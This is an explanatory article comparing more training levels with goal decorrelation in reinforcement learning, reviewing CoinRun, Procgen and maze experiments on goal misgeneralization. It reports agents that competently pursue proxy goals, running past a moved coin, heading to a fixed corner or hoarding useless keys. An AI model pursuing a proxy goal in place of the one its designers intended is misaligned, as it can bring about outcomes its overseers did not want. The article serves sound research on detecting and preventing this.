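# More training levels and decorrelated goals: two kinds of diversity in reinforcement learning

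## Levels, goals and proxies in CoinRun and the maze games

Training diversity is the variety of situations in which an artificial agent practices a task before it has to cope with new ones. Researchers in reinforcement learning use the phrase for two different things: having many training levels, and varying the goal separately from features that could be mistaken for it. An experiment with a simple video game called CoinRun shows that training can have the first without the second. The player runs from left to right through an obstacle course and is rewarded only for picking up a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 courses, all with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested it on courses with the coin somewhere else. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin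 and continued to the end. The training courses were enough for it to learn to play, but they gave it no reason to treat the coin and the end of the course as different things, because the two were always in the same place.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In these experiments, the agent is a neural network. It receives an observation (in CoinRun, a small color image of the game), chooses an action, and sometimes gets a numerical reward from a reward function that its designers wrote. A training algorithm then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called the agent's policy, and one play-through is called an episode.

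### Two games and their level generators

A level is one instance of a game, with its own layout, obstacles and object positions. A program called the level generator builds each level from a seed, a number that determines every random choice the program makes, so the same seed always produces the same level. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed CoinRun this way so that they could control how many levels an agent trained on and test it on levels it had never seen. With about four billion seeds available, they gave one agent a new level in every episode, roughly two million in all.

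In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right. Saws, pacing enemies and chasms lie between them, and any of these kills the character. The only reward is a fixed amount for taking the coin (10 points in the version that Langosco and colleagues used). The episode ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

CoinRun later became part of OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), a suite of 16 games, each with its own level generator. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) lists what each generator varies. CoinRun's varies the number and type of platform sections, the location of crates, the location and type of obstacles, and the artwork and backgrounds. The list does not include the coin's position, which is always at the far right, so the coin and the end of the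 level occur together however many levels the generator produces.

In the second game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese in a maze. The standard Procgen version places the cheese at random, in mazes that range from 3×3 to 25×25. Langosco and colleagues changed the generator so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, then returned to random placement for the test. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a simpler version that uses the upper left corner instead. Their maze is a 13×13 grid in which each free square becomes a wall with 25% probability. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 128 steps.

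The experimenters created the same condition in the two games by making opposite changes. Standard CoinRun links the coin to the end of the level, and they broke that link for the test. The standard maze game has no such link, so they added one for training.

The intended goal is the object the agent is rewarded for reaching, either the coin or the cheese. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training, such as reaching the right-hand end of the level or reaching the corner. The proxy is a description of how a trained agent behaves, not part of the reward function, and more than one description may fit. Langosco and colleagues point out that their CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than just moving right, and they ran further experiments to distinguish the two.

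### Failing to play and playing for the wrong thing

An agent that scores badly on new levels may have lost its competence, which is a capability failure, or it may be competently pursuing the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give an example of each with the same agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes each episode. In training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it.

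When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it around the obstacles as smoothly as it had followed the expert, and collected repeated penalties. The agent observed its past rewards, so it could have noticed that it was being penalized. It did worse than an incompetent agent that stood still or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

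The same split applies in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues count a capability failure when the agent dies or gets stuck and so reaches neither the coin nor the end. They count goal misgeneralization when it reaches the end but misses the coin. The *Goal Misgeneralization* video page has clips of goal misgeneralization from a replication by Shah and colleagues. In them, the agent dodges monsters to the end of the level, misses the coin, and waits there until the episode times out with zero reward. The team picked the clips by hand, so they don't show how common the behavior is.

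Langosco and colleagues tried to make this distinction without relying on an observer's impression. They compared two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the policy is pursuing some reward function and one in which it is a fixed rule that optimizes nothing. By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent gets a low reward on the new levels and the first explanation fits its path better than the second.

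Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on scripted paths in a 20×20 grid. Paths that went efficiently to the goal's old position were classified as goal-directed with probability 0.9999. For paths that imitated a memorized route and moved at random whenever they were off it, the probability was 0.07. The definition therefore sorts clear cases correctly, but this test doesn't show that anyone can apply it to a trained agent in a large game, and Langosco and colleagues say that the computation quickly becomes intractable. In CoinRun and the mazes, whether an agent is goal-directed is judged from where it goes.

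Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting. This seems right to me as a matter of ordinary usage, though it is harder to test.

### Levels that separate the two goals

In a distinguishing level, an agent can pursue the proxy goal as well as possible and still earn clearly less than the maximum reward. In a non-distinguishing level, behavior that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so training on such levels never discourages the agent from pursuing the proxy.

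Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this exact. Let θ be a level and π a policy, and let V(π, θ) be the return that the policy can expect in that level under the intended goal. The return is the sum of the rewards, with each reward shrinking by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so that sooner is better. Let Ṽ(π, θ) be the same sum for the proxy goal. The level is non-distinguishing if

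argmax Ṽ(π, θ) ⊆ argmax V(π, θ),

where argmax stands for the set of policies with the highest return. In words: every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. The level is C-distinguishing, for some constant C of zero or more, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best intended return by more than C. With C = 0 every level belongs to one class or the other. A larger C leaves some levels in between, where the proxy costs something but not much.

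Three small mazes show how the definition works. M is the mouse, the asterisk is the cheese, and # is a wall. The proxy goal is to reach the upper left corner for the first time.

```
Cheese in corner     Cheese moved     Cheese walled in

    * . . .            . . . .            . . . .
    . # . .            . # . .            . # . .
    . . # .            . . # .            . . # #
    . M . .            . M . *            . M # *
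```

Take a discount factor of 0.9, so that reaching the cheese on step d earns 0.9 to the power d − 1.

With the cheese in the corner, a policy that is optimal for the proxy reaches the corner in four steps. That is also the fastest way to the cheese and earns 0.73, the most possible in this maze, so the level is non-distinguishing.

With the cheese moved, the best policy walks two squares to the right and earns 0.9. A policy that is optimal for the proxy walks four squares to the corner. It may do anything after that, because the proxy rewards only the first arrival. If it stays in the corner until time runs out, it earns 0. If it goes back for the cheese, it arrives on step ten and earns 0.39. The level is distinguishing for any C below 0.9, because one proxy-optimal policy with a shortfall that large is enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing because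 some proxy-optimal policies lose more than others, and some may lose nothing.

When the cheese is walled in, no policy can reach it, so every policy gets a reward of 0. Every policy is therefore optimal for the intended goal, including those that head for the corner. This makes the level non-distinguishing even though the cheese is nowhere near the corner. The level also gives no training signal, because the reward is the same whatever the agent does.

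In the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, random walls sometimes seal off the cheese, and random placement sometimes puts it in the corner. They classify levels only by whether the cheese is away from the corner, so the true proportion of distinguishing levels is slightly lower than the one they report. In CoinRun, an agent running for the end of the level may pick up a moved coin by accident because it lies in the agent's path. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

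### Number of levels and distinguishing share

N is the number of distinct levels in the training set, and the distinguishing share, α, is the proportion of those levels that are distinguishing. When the generator supplies a new level for every episode, N has no fixed limit and α is the probability that each new level is distinguishing.

An experimenter can change the number of levels, N, or the fraction of distinguishing levels, α, without changing the other. Drawing more seeds from the same generator raises N and leaves α the same, apart from random variation. Decorrelation, which means changing the generator so that the coin is sometimes elsewhere, raises α at the same N. A set of 500 levels with α = 0.1 contains 50 distinguishing levels, while the 100,000 levels in the opening example contain none because α was 0.

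In their CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues varied N from 100 to 16,000 levels and also trained on unlimited levels. In their Procgen paper, they varied it from 100 to 100,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead varied α, from one level in 100,000 to one in ten, and included 0 and 1 for comparison.

The literature uses "diversity" for both more training levels and decorrelated goals. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues name high diversity as a design criterion, meaning that the generator has as much freedom as possible over a level's appearance and contents. Shah and colleagues speak of increasing diversity when they let the coin appear over a wider stretch of the level. Their replication of CoinRun already drew on almost 100 million training levels, so they were unlikely to be addressing a shortage of levels.

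Langosco and colleagues use "diversity" in both senses within a page. They first say that the diversity of Procgen's generated levels forces an agent to learn general strategies, but that this is not enough to prevent goal misgeneralization, for which "diversity of a different sort is needed". In the CoinRun experiment that follows, a training set is more diverse when a larger share of its levels have a randomly placed coin (a higher α), not when it has more levels (a larger N).

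## The case for more levels

The simplest way to prepare an agent for new situations is to train it on more of them. With a level generator, adding levels takes almost no effort, and the designer doesn't have to guess what the agent might get wrong. The strongest form of this view is that any trick that works only in particular levels stops helping once there are enough levels, so the agent has to learn the game itself. The CoinRun and Procgen experiments support this well for skill at playing.

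### How many levels it takes

In their CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues trained every agent for 256 million time steps, whatever the size of its training set. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They trained two networks: Nature-CNN, a small image-processing network with three convolutional layers, and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. For each network, they ran the experiment five times with new training sets and tested each agent over 10,000 episodes on levels it had never seen. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agents completed.

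| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
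| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks complete nearly every training level but only two-thirds of the new ones. For IMPALA-CNN, this gap shrinks from 33 percentage points to less than 2 at 4,000 levels and less than 1 at 8,000. Nature-CNN still has a gap of 12 points at 4,000 levels and nearly 2 at 16,000. Its gap narrows partly because its success on training levels falls from 99% to about 89%, apparently because the small network can memorize 100 levels but not several thousand.

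The two networks have the same test score after training on 100 levels, but at 2,000 levels the better network is 15 points ahead. Cobbe and colleagues also tried other remedies on a fixed set of 500 levels, including penalizing large network weights, covering random patches of the image, and adding randomness to the agent's actions. All of these improved test performance, and randomness in the actions helped most. Other factors therefore matter besides the number of levels, but IMPALA-CNN with unlimited levels reached 98% without any of these additions.

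Other games needed far more levels. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the 9×9 patch of squares around it, in mazes up to 25 squares wide. Test success was 68% with 1,000 training levels, 87% with 16,000 and 98% with 64,000, and the gap disappeared only at 128,000. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several coins scattered at random, the average test return rose from 2.2 with 100 levels to 15.2 with 409,600.

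For the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 16 games, with 200 million time steps of training. In almost every game, agents overfitted strongly to the small sets of training levels, doing much better on those than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

### Why training scores can rise too

In many Procgen games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also improved performance on the training levels. This is surprising because in supervised learning, a larger training set is usually harder to fit. The same pattern appears in CoinRun-Platforms, where the average training return fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 15.2 with 409,600.

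Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Levels from the same generator vary widely in difficulty, and an agent can learn on the easy ones what it needs for the hard ones. A small set has fewer easy levels. In the extreme case, the agent trains on one hard level, where it may never reach the reward by chance and so has nothing to learn from. The team picked one hard level in each of eight games, including CoinRun and Maze. PPO scored an average of zero on each, even after 200 million time steps.

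They also tried training agents on levels in a fixed order. Each episode started on the first level, the agent advanced when it completed a level, and the episode ended at the agent's first failure. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. When the experimenters tested them on the levels in random order, performance collapsed. The agents had learned almost nothing they could use elsewhere, although their training scores had suggested steady progress. Having many levels therefore doesn't help if the agent practices only the first few.

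### How new layouts defeat memorization

Suppose an agent jumps over a saw in its first CoinRun level and reaches the coin. The training algorithm makes that jump more likely the next time the network receives a similar image. The image contains the saw, a background, a crate and a stretch of platform, and the network could tie the jump to any of them. Procgen games are deterministic, so the same actions in the same level always have the same result, and a jump tied to the crate works as well in this level as one tied to the saw.

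With few levels, the network can learn what to do at each landmark in each level, and it plays each level many times. CoinRun episodes last about 100 steps on average, according to Cobbe and colleagues' blog post summarizing the study, so 256 million steps amount to roughly 2.5 million episodes. An agent with 100 levels plays each about 25,000 times, while an agent with 16,000 levels plays each about 160 times.

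A new level puts the crate somewhere else. An agent that jumps when it reaches a crate now lands on a saw and gets no reward, while one that jumps when it reaches a saw survives. The updates that follow therefore favor responding to the saw. Each extra level adds more landmarks to memorize, but the rule about saws works in all of them. If every episode has a new level, the agent never gets another chance to earn reward from a response tied to one level's landmarks.

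Changing the layout stops a memorized route from earning the full reward, just as moving the coin does for the habit of running to the end. This is the best argument for relying mainly on more levels. Designers don't have to list the possible shortcuts, because any that depend on something the generator varies will fail.

Variety also helps when agents learn from example play-throughs. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) gave agents recorded play-throughs to imitate before or during their own training. In two Procgen games, the diversity of the recordings mattered more than how close they were to perfect play.

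### Not knowing which game it is

A small training set causes another problem besides memorization. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that a limited number of levels also leaves the agent uncertain which game it is in. In their example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favors the map. If it then misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, it would have done better to look through the windows.

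To put this formally, let M be a possible game, with its rules and rewards, and let D be the evidence from the training levels. Many different games may fit the same evidence. If P(M | D) is the probability of each game given that evidence, and J_M(π) is the return of policy π in game M, then the return to expect at test time is

J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D).

The best policy is the one that does best on average over all the games that are still possible. It may not be the best policy for any one of them. Ghosh and colleagues call this averaged problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. Here the agent can't see which game it is playing, and only because it has had too little training to work that out.

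They demonstrated the problem with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and names its category, losing one point for each wrong guess until it gets the answer right. Suppose that after training it is 80% confident in one label and 20% in another. A standard agent always names the likelier label, so in one case in five it repeats the same wrong answer until the episode ends. An agent that tries the other label after a mistake loses only 0.2 points on average.

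Even an agent without memory can do better than the standard one by guessing at random in the right proportions. If it names the correct label with probability q on each try, it makes 1/q − 1 wrong guesses on average. To minimize the expected number of wrong guesses, it should choose each label in proportion to the square root of the probability that it is correct. In the example, the agent chooses one label two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, and loses 0.8 points on average.

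Some recent Procgen results fit this account. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested the same trained agents both by sampling each action according to the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. On new levels of Miner, a digging game, sampling scored 5.93, while always taking the most probable action scored 0.60, below the 1.17 that completely random actions earn. However, Keshari did not isolate the cause, and always taking the most probable action worked better in FruitBot and BossFight.

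Training longer on too few levels can even make an agent worse on new ones. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a PPO agent on 50 levels of Maze, its test return fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started with. Their own algorithm avoided this decline. The algorithm trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes them for disagreeing, so that the combined policy acts cautiously where it has little evidence. With 200 training levels, it beat PPO on new levels in three of four games.

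A better algorithm can therefore make up for some missing levels. More levels reduce the uncertainty itself, because each can rule out some of the games the agent might be in. The reward function is part of a game's definition, so a supporter of this view could expect more levels to settle what the agent should pursue as well as how it should play.

### What the networks learned to see

Test scores show that training on more levels makes agents play better, but not what changes inside the network. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) examined these changes in CoinRun. Their network outputs action probabilities and an estimate of how likely the agent is to complete the level. They traced which parts of the image pushed this estimate up or down, and grouped the results into a small number of features.

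In a network trained on a constant supply of new levels, the features detected objects such as coins, saws and enemies. To check that the network used these features, the team edited its weights to remove the saw feature. The share of levels that the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to enemies hardly changed.

By contrast, when a network was trained on only 100 levels, its estimate of success rose smoothly through the episode, which suggests that it had memorized how many steps remained. The features behind the estimate focused on irrelevant background objects. Both findings are consistent with the memorization that the test scores imply.

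Hilton and colleagues then trained two networks at each of seven training-set sizes. Two researchers judged how many of each network's eight features were interpretable, meaning that a feature consistently tracked the same objects and affected the estimate in a way that made sense. The table shows the average results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
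| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

Both measures rise most between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, but the ratings are rough. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from the graphs, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear.

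From these results, the team proposed the diversity hypothesis, which states that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data is diverse enough at that level. CoinRun randomizes the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features track objects. The game has few visual patterns, and the network's early layers seem mostly to have memorized combinations of colors. Its rules are few and simple, and the features in the later layers were hard to interpret. Hilton and colleagues, however, call the hypothesis "highly unproven". When they also varied the artwork, one of their methods for visualizing features worked no better than before, so they suggested that diversity may matter only where the task depends on it.

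If the hypothesis held for goals as well as for visual features, a network would form a clear representation of its goal only if training varied the goal separately from everything else. More CoinRun levels would give the network a good coin detector, as they did here, but would not make it treat the coin as its goal. Hilton and colleagues point out that a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. Suppose seeing the end should raise the network's estimate of success by 2%. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and the estimate would be about the same. So the hypothesis supports adding levels only if the new levels vary the goal independently of other features.

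### Newer evidence on the number of levels

Much current Procgen research doesn't vary the number of levels. Cobbe and colleagues recommended 200 training levels for the easy version of the games, and Keshari's study and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) both use that number. Keshari's results do show the effect of training longer on the same set of levels. In Heist, a game of locks and keys, training for 25 million steps instead of 8 million raised the return on training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play. The return on new levels was no better than random play at 8 million steps and did not change with the longer training.

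In the closest recent counterpart to the original experiments, *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained agents to play Super Mario Bros. on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 new ones. They rewarded every agent for progress and for finishing. The runner got no other rewards, while the collector was also rewarded for coins and power-ups, and the killer for defeating enemies. The runner's win rate rose from 9% to 65% and the collector's from 20% to 86%. The killer's peaked at 82% with 10,000 levels, then dropped to 68% with 50,000. These rates are generous because a level counted as won if any of ten attempts succeeded.

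Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer may have had too little practice on each level, because total training time was the same for every set and a larger set meant fewer visits to each level. They also say that they varied only the number of levels and did not measure how diverse the levels were. Still, their results separate skill from goals to some extent. At 50,000 levels, the collector picked up 85% of the coins and the runner only 25%, although both had trained on the same set of levels. The difference came from the reward, as collecting coins in this game often requires a detour.

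The pattern is similar outside these games. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its Skipper planning agents and the baseline agent both generalized better as the number of training tasks grew. In *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), agents that operate software through its graphical interface improved steadily as the training set grew from 240 to 480 to 969 artificial apps, though the test apps were also artificial.

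The types of tasks used in training can matter even when the number of tasks stays the same. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training a language model on 20,000 coding problems of one type with training it on 20,000 problems of four types. Training on four types gave better results on mathematics problems, which were not in the training data. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks mainly builds competence within a fixed set of rules, and that agents also need practice in environments where the rules change.

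### What a standard test score misses

Cobbe and colleagues tested their CoinRun agents on levels with the coin in its usual place, so an agent whose goal is the coin would earn the same reward on every level as one whose goal is to reach the end. Their scores would match whether the test used 10,000 new levels or a million. IMPALA-CNN's 98% score measures how reliably the agent gets past the obstacles, but it isn't evidence about which of the two goals the agent has.

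Whether a Procgen score has this blind spot depends on what the game's generator varies. Ninja has it too, because the mushroom that earns the reward is always at the end of the level. The standard maze game places its cheese randomly, so experimenters would notice an agent that always went to one corner, because it would score badly. But scores in standard CoinRun would not reveal the problem with the agents that Langosco and colleagues later saw run past a moved coin.

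## Why more levels cannot separate goals that always agree

In standard CoinRun, α stays at 0 no matter how many levels the agent trains on. If decorrelation is a separate requirement, extra levels improve the agent's play but give it no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level. The same argument applies to any game in which the proxy and the intended goal always agree.

### Full reward in every level

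Suppose an agent trains on N levels, θ₁ to θ_N, and none of them is distinguishing. Training tries to maximize the average return:

A(π) = [V(π, θ₁) + V(π, θ₂) + … + V(π, θ_N)] / N

If a policy is optimal for the proxy in every level, then by the definition of a non-distinguishing level it is also optimal for the intended goal in every level. Each term in the sum is therefore as large as it can be, and so is the average, whether N is ten or ten million. A policy that pursues the intended goal can equal this score but can't beat it.

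Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result, for goals scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy counts as good enough if its average return in training is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, at least one good-enough policy pursues the proxy wherever the two goals disagree. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average return in training is at most α below the best possible. If a share β of the levels after training are C-distinguishing, its average return after training is more than βC below the best possible.

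When α = 0, the condition holds even for ε = 0. A flawless training algorithm could therefore still produce the proxy-seeking policy, so training longer or using a better optimizer would not rule it out.

For the same reason, more levels cannot help the agent work out which of two games it is in if both games always give the same rewards. Suppose one game rewards taking the coin and the other rewards reaching the end. By Bayes' rule, each training level multiplies the odds of the first game against the second by the probability of the observed rewards in the first game divided by their probability in the second. If the rewards match in every level, this ratio is always 1, so the odds after a million levels are the same as before training.

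Langosco and colleagues compare this to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer a reward function by watching an agent act. If the agent's behavior is optimal under two reward functions, the observer can't tell which one is right by watching more of the same behavior. The observer needs to see the agent in a situation where the optimal behavior differs between the two.

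### What the generator varies and what it ties together

A toy game shows which features more levels can rule out. The agent stands in the middle of a corridor and goes left or right. Each level has a coin on one side worth a reward of 1, a crate on one side, a tall wall closing off one end, and a red or blue background. The generator picks the coin's side, the crate's side and the background independently at random, but it always puts the wall on the same side as the coin. The crate and the background are free features, and the coin and the wall are a tied pair.

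This generator can produce eight different levels. The table gives the reward that four simple rules earn in each.

| Coin and wall | Crate | Background | Go to the coin | Go to the wall | Go to the crate | Right if red, left if blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Left | Red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Right | Blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Left | Blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
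| Left | Left | Blue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left | Right | Blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left | Left | Red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left | Right | Red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **8** | **8** | **4** | **4** |

An agent that trains only on the first level could learn any of the four rules. The second level rules out the rule based on the crate, and the third rules out the one based on the background. If levels are drawn at random, the crate rule has a one-in-two chance of being right on each level, so its chance of being right on all of the first ten is 1 in 1,024. The rule about the wall is right on every level, however many are drawn.

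More levels decorrelate the goal only from features that the generator varies independently. Adding more of these features doesn't separate the coin from the wall. With ten more features that each take two values, the generator could produce 8,192 different levels, but the coin and the wall would still be on the same side in all of them.

The number of levels matters for the tied pair only if the generator sometimes produces a level where the two goals disagree. If it put the wall opposite the coin in one level in a hundred, a set of 500 levels would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one such level. At α = 0, the chance is zero for a set of any size.

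Real generators have many more features, but designers can sort them in the same way. The next table sorts the features of the four training set-ups that Langosco and colleagues used.

| Game | Varied between levels | Tied together or fixed | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Platforms, crates, obstacles, artwork | Coin and right-hand end | Move right |
| Maze with cheese | Maze layout and size | Cheese and upper right corner | Go to the corner |
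| Maze with a yellow line | Maze layout and size, position of the line, background | Yellow color and line shape | Go to the yellow object |
| Keys and chests | Maze layout | Twice as many chests as keys | Collect keys |

### Results without distinguishing levels

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, unless they stated otherwise. The result in the cheese maze matched the one in CoinRun. When the cheese was not in the upper right corner, the agent ignored it and went to that corner.

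The coin had some influence on the CoinRun agent. When the coin was moved, agents that had always trained with it at the end of the level missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. But the network's actor, which chooses the actions in PPO, and its critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, had learned different proxies. The team compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

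The team then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall. An actor with the same goal would have stopped there, but the agent kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 trials in which it got that far. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. Both proxies fit the training levels, so the rewards did not force the two parts of the network to agree.

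The yellow-line maze separates two visual features instead of an object and a place. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random position, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to get there. The training levels never showed whether color or shape mattered, so whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted.

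The 89% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The game shrinks each image from 512×512 pixels to 64×64 before the network receives it. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that, in a sample of 100 levels, this made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent may often have gone to the gem because it was the only object it could see.

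In keys and chests, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

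In this game, α isn't exactly 0. Even when keys are scarce, an agent that values them for their own sake may take a detour that delays opening a chest, and discounting then slightly reduces the chest's reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "approximately" non-distinguishing. Pursuing the intended goal did earn slightly more reward, but the difference was too small to prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal.

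### A new level every time

A supporter of more levels could reply that 100,000 wasn't enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three similar gridworld games using domain randomization, which generated a new batch of levels for every update cycle. Each cycle ran 256 copies of the game for 128 steps each, or 32,768 steps in total. Training for 200 million steps takes about 6,100 cycles, so the agent sees about 1.56 million levels if each copy plays one level per cycle. Training on the keys and chests game ran for 400 million steps, which gives about 3.1 million levels.

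In the game with the cheese in the corner, walls made the cheese unreachable in about 18% of the non-distinguishing levels, so the agent could learn from only about 1.28 million of them.

At α = 0, the agents still learned the proxy. They did well in new levels of the kind they had trained on and badly in levels that separated the goals. To check whether incompetence explained the failures, the team also scored the agents as if the proxy had been the goal. By that measure they did well, reliably reaching the corner in the corner game, for example. Shah and colleagues' replication of CoinRun, which drew on almost 100 million levels, had also produced agents that ran past the coin.

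None of these teams varied N while holding α at 0, so their results don't show how adding levels changes the failure rate. They do show that an agent can still learn the proxy from a very large training set.

Another experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues comes closer to testing the distinction between free and tied features. One of their training methods edits levels during training. In the main version for the corner game, the edits changed only free features, by adding or removing walls and moving the mouse's starting position. The cheese stayed where it was, so at α = 0 the method produced many new levels but none with the cheese away from the corner, and the agents still learned the wrong goal. When the team let the edits also move the cheese, which was the tied feature, the method prevented goal misgeneralization even though the original generator still had α = 0.

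### How more levels can expose a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training levels must be diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that work elsewhere, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not later. More levels help meet the first condition. An agent that has memorized a few levels gets stuck or dies in a new one, so it never gets far enough to pursue any goal competently.

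CoinRun test scores from Cobbe and colleagues show how large this effect could be. For the better network, scores rose from about 67% with 100 training levels to 98% with unlimited levels. Suppose that the agents in both cases were heading for the end of the level, and that moving the coin would not affect how well they played. Then they would reach the end just as often with the coin moved, except in levels where they hit the coin by accident. The measured rate of goal misgeneralization would be nearly half again as high with unlimited levels, although the agents had the same goal.

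For this reason, a rise in goal misgeneralization as N grows wouldn't prove that extra levels had made the goal worse. The agent may have had the wrong goal all along and become able to reach it only with more levels. The change could still be harmful. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Citing Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly argue that better capability generalization in advanced systems could make matters worse if the goal remains wrong.

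### What picks the goal when reward doesn't

If two goals always earn the same reward, which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and training algorithm to find some solutions more easily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they provide more frequent feedback. In CoinRun, the agent can move right without learning to detect the coin. In keys and chests, the agent has to pick up a key before it can open a chest, so it can pursue key collection earlier and more often.

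Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the effect of easier features in a maze where the cheese lies on a dish. The cheese is the intended goal and the dish is the proxy. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, called channels, that mark where things are. One channel marked the cheese, and the experimenters varied how many identical channels marked the dish. With one channel for each object, the agents were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Extra dish channels made agents trained with domain randomization significantly more likely to pursue the dish. These channels only made the dish easier for the network to detect, since they carried no new information and left the levels and rewards unchanged.

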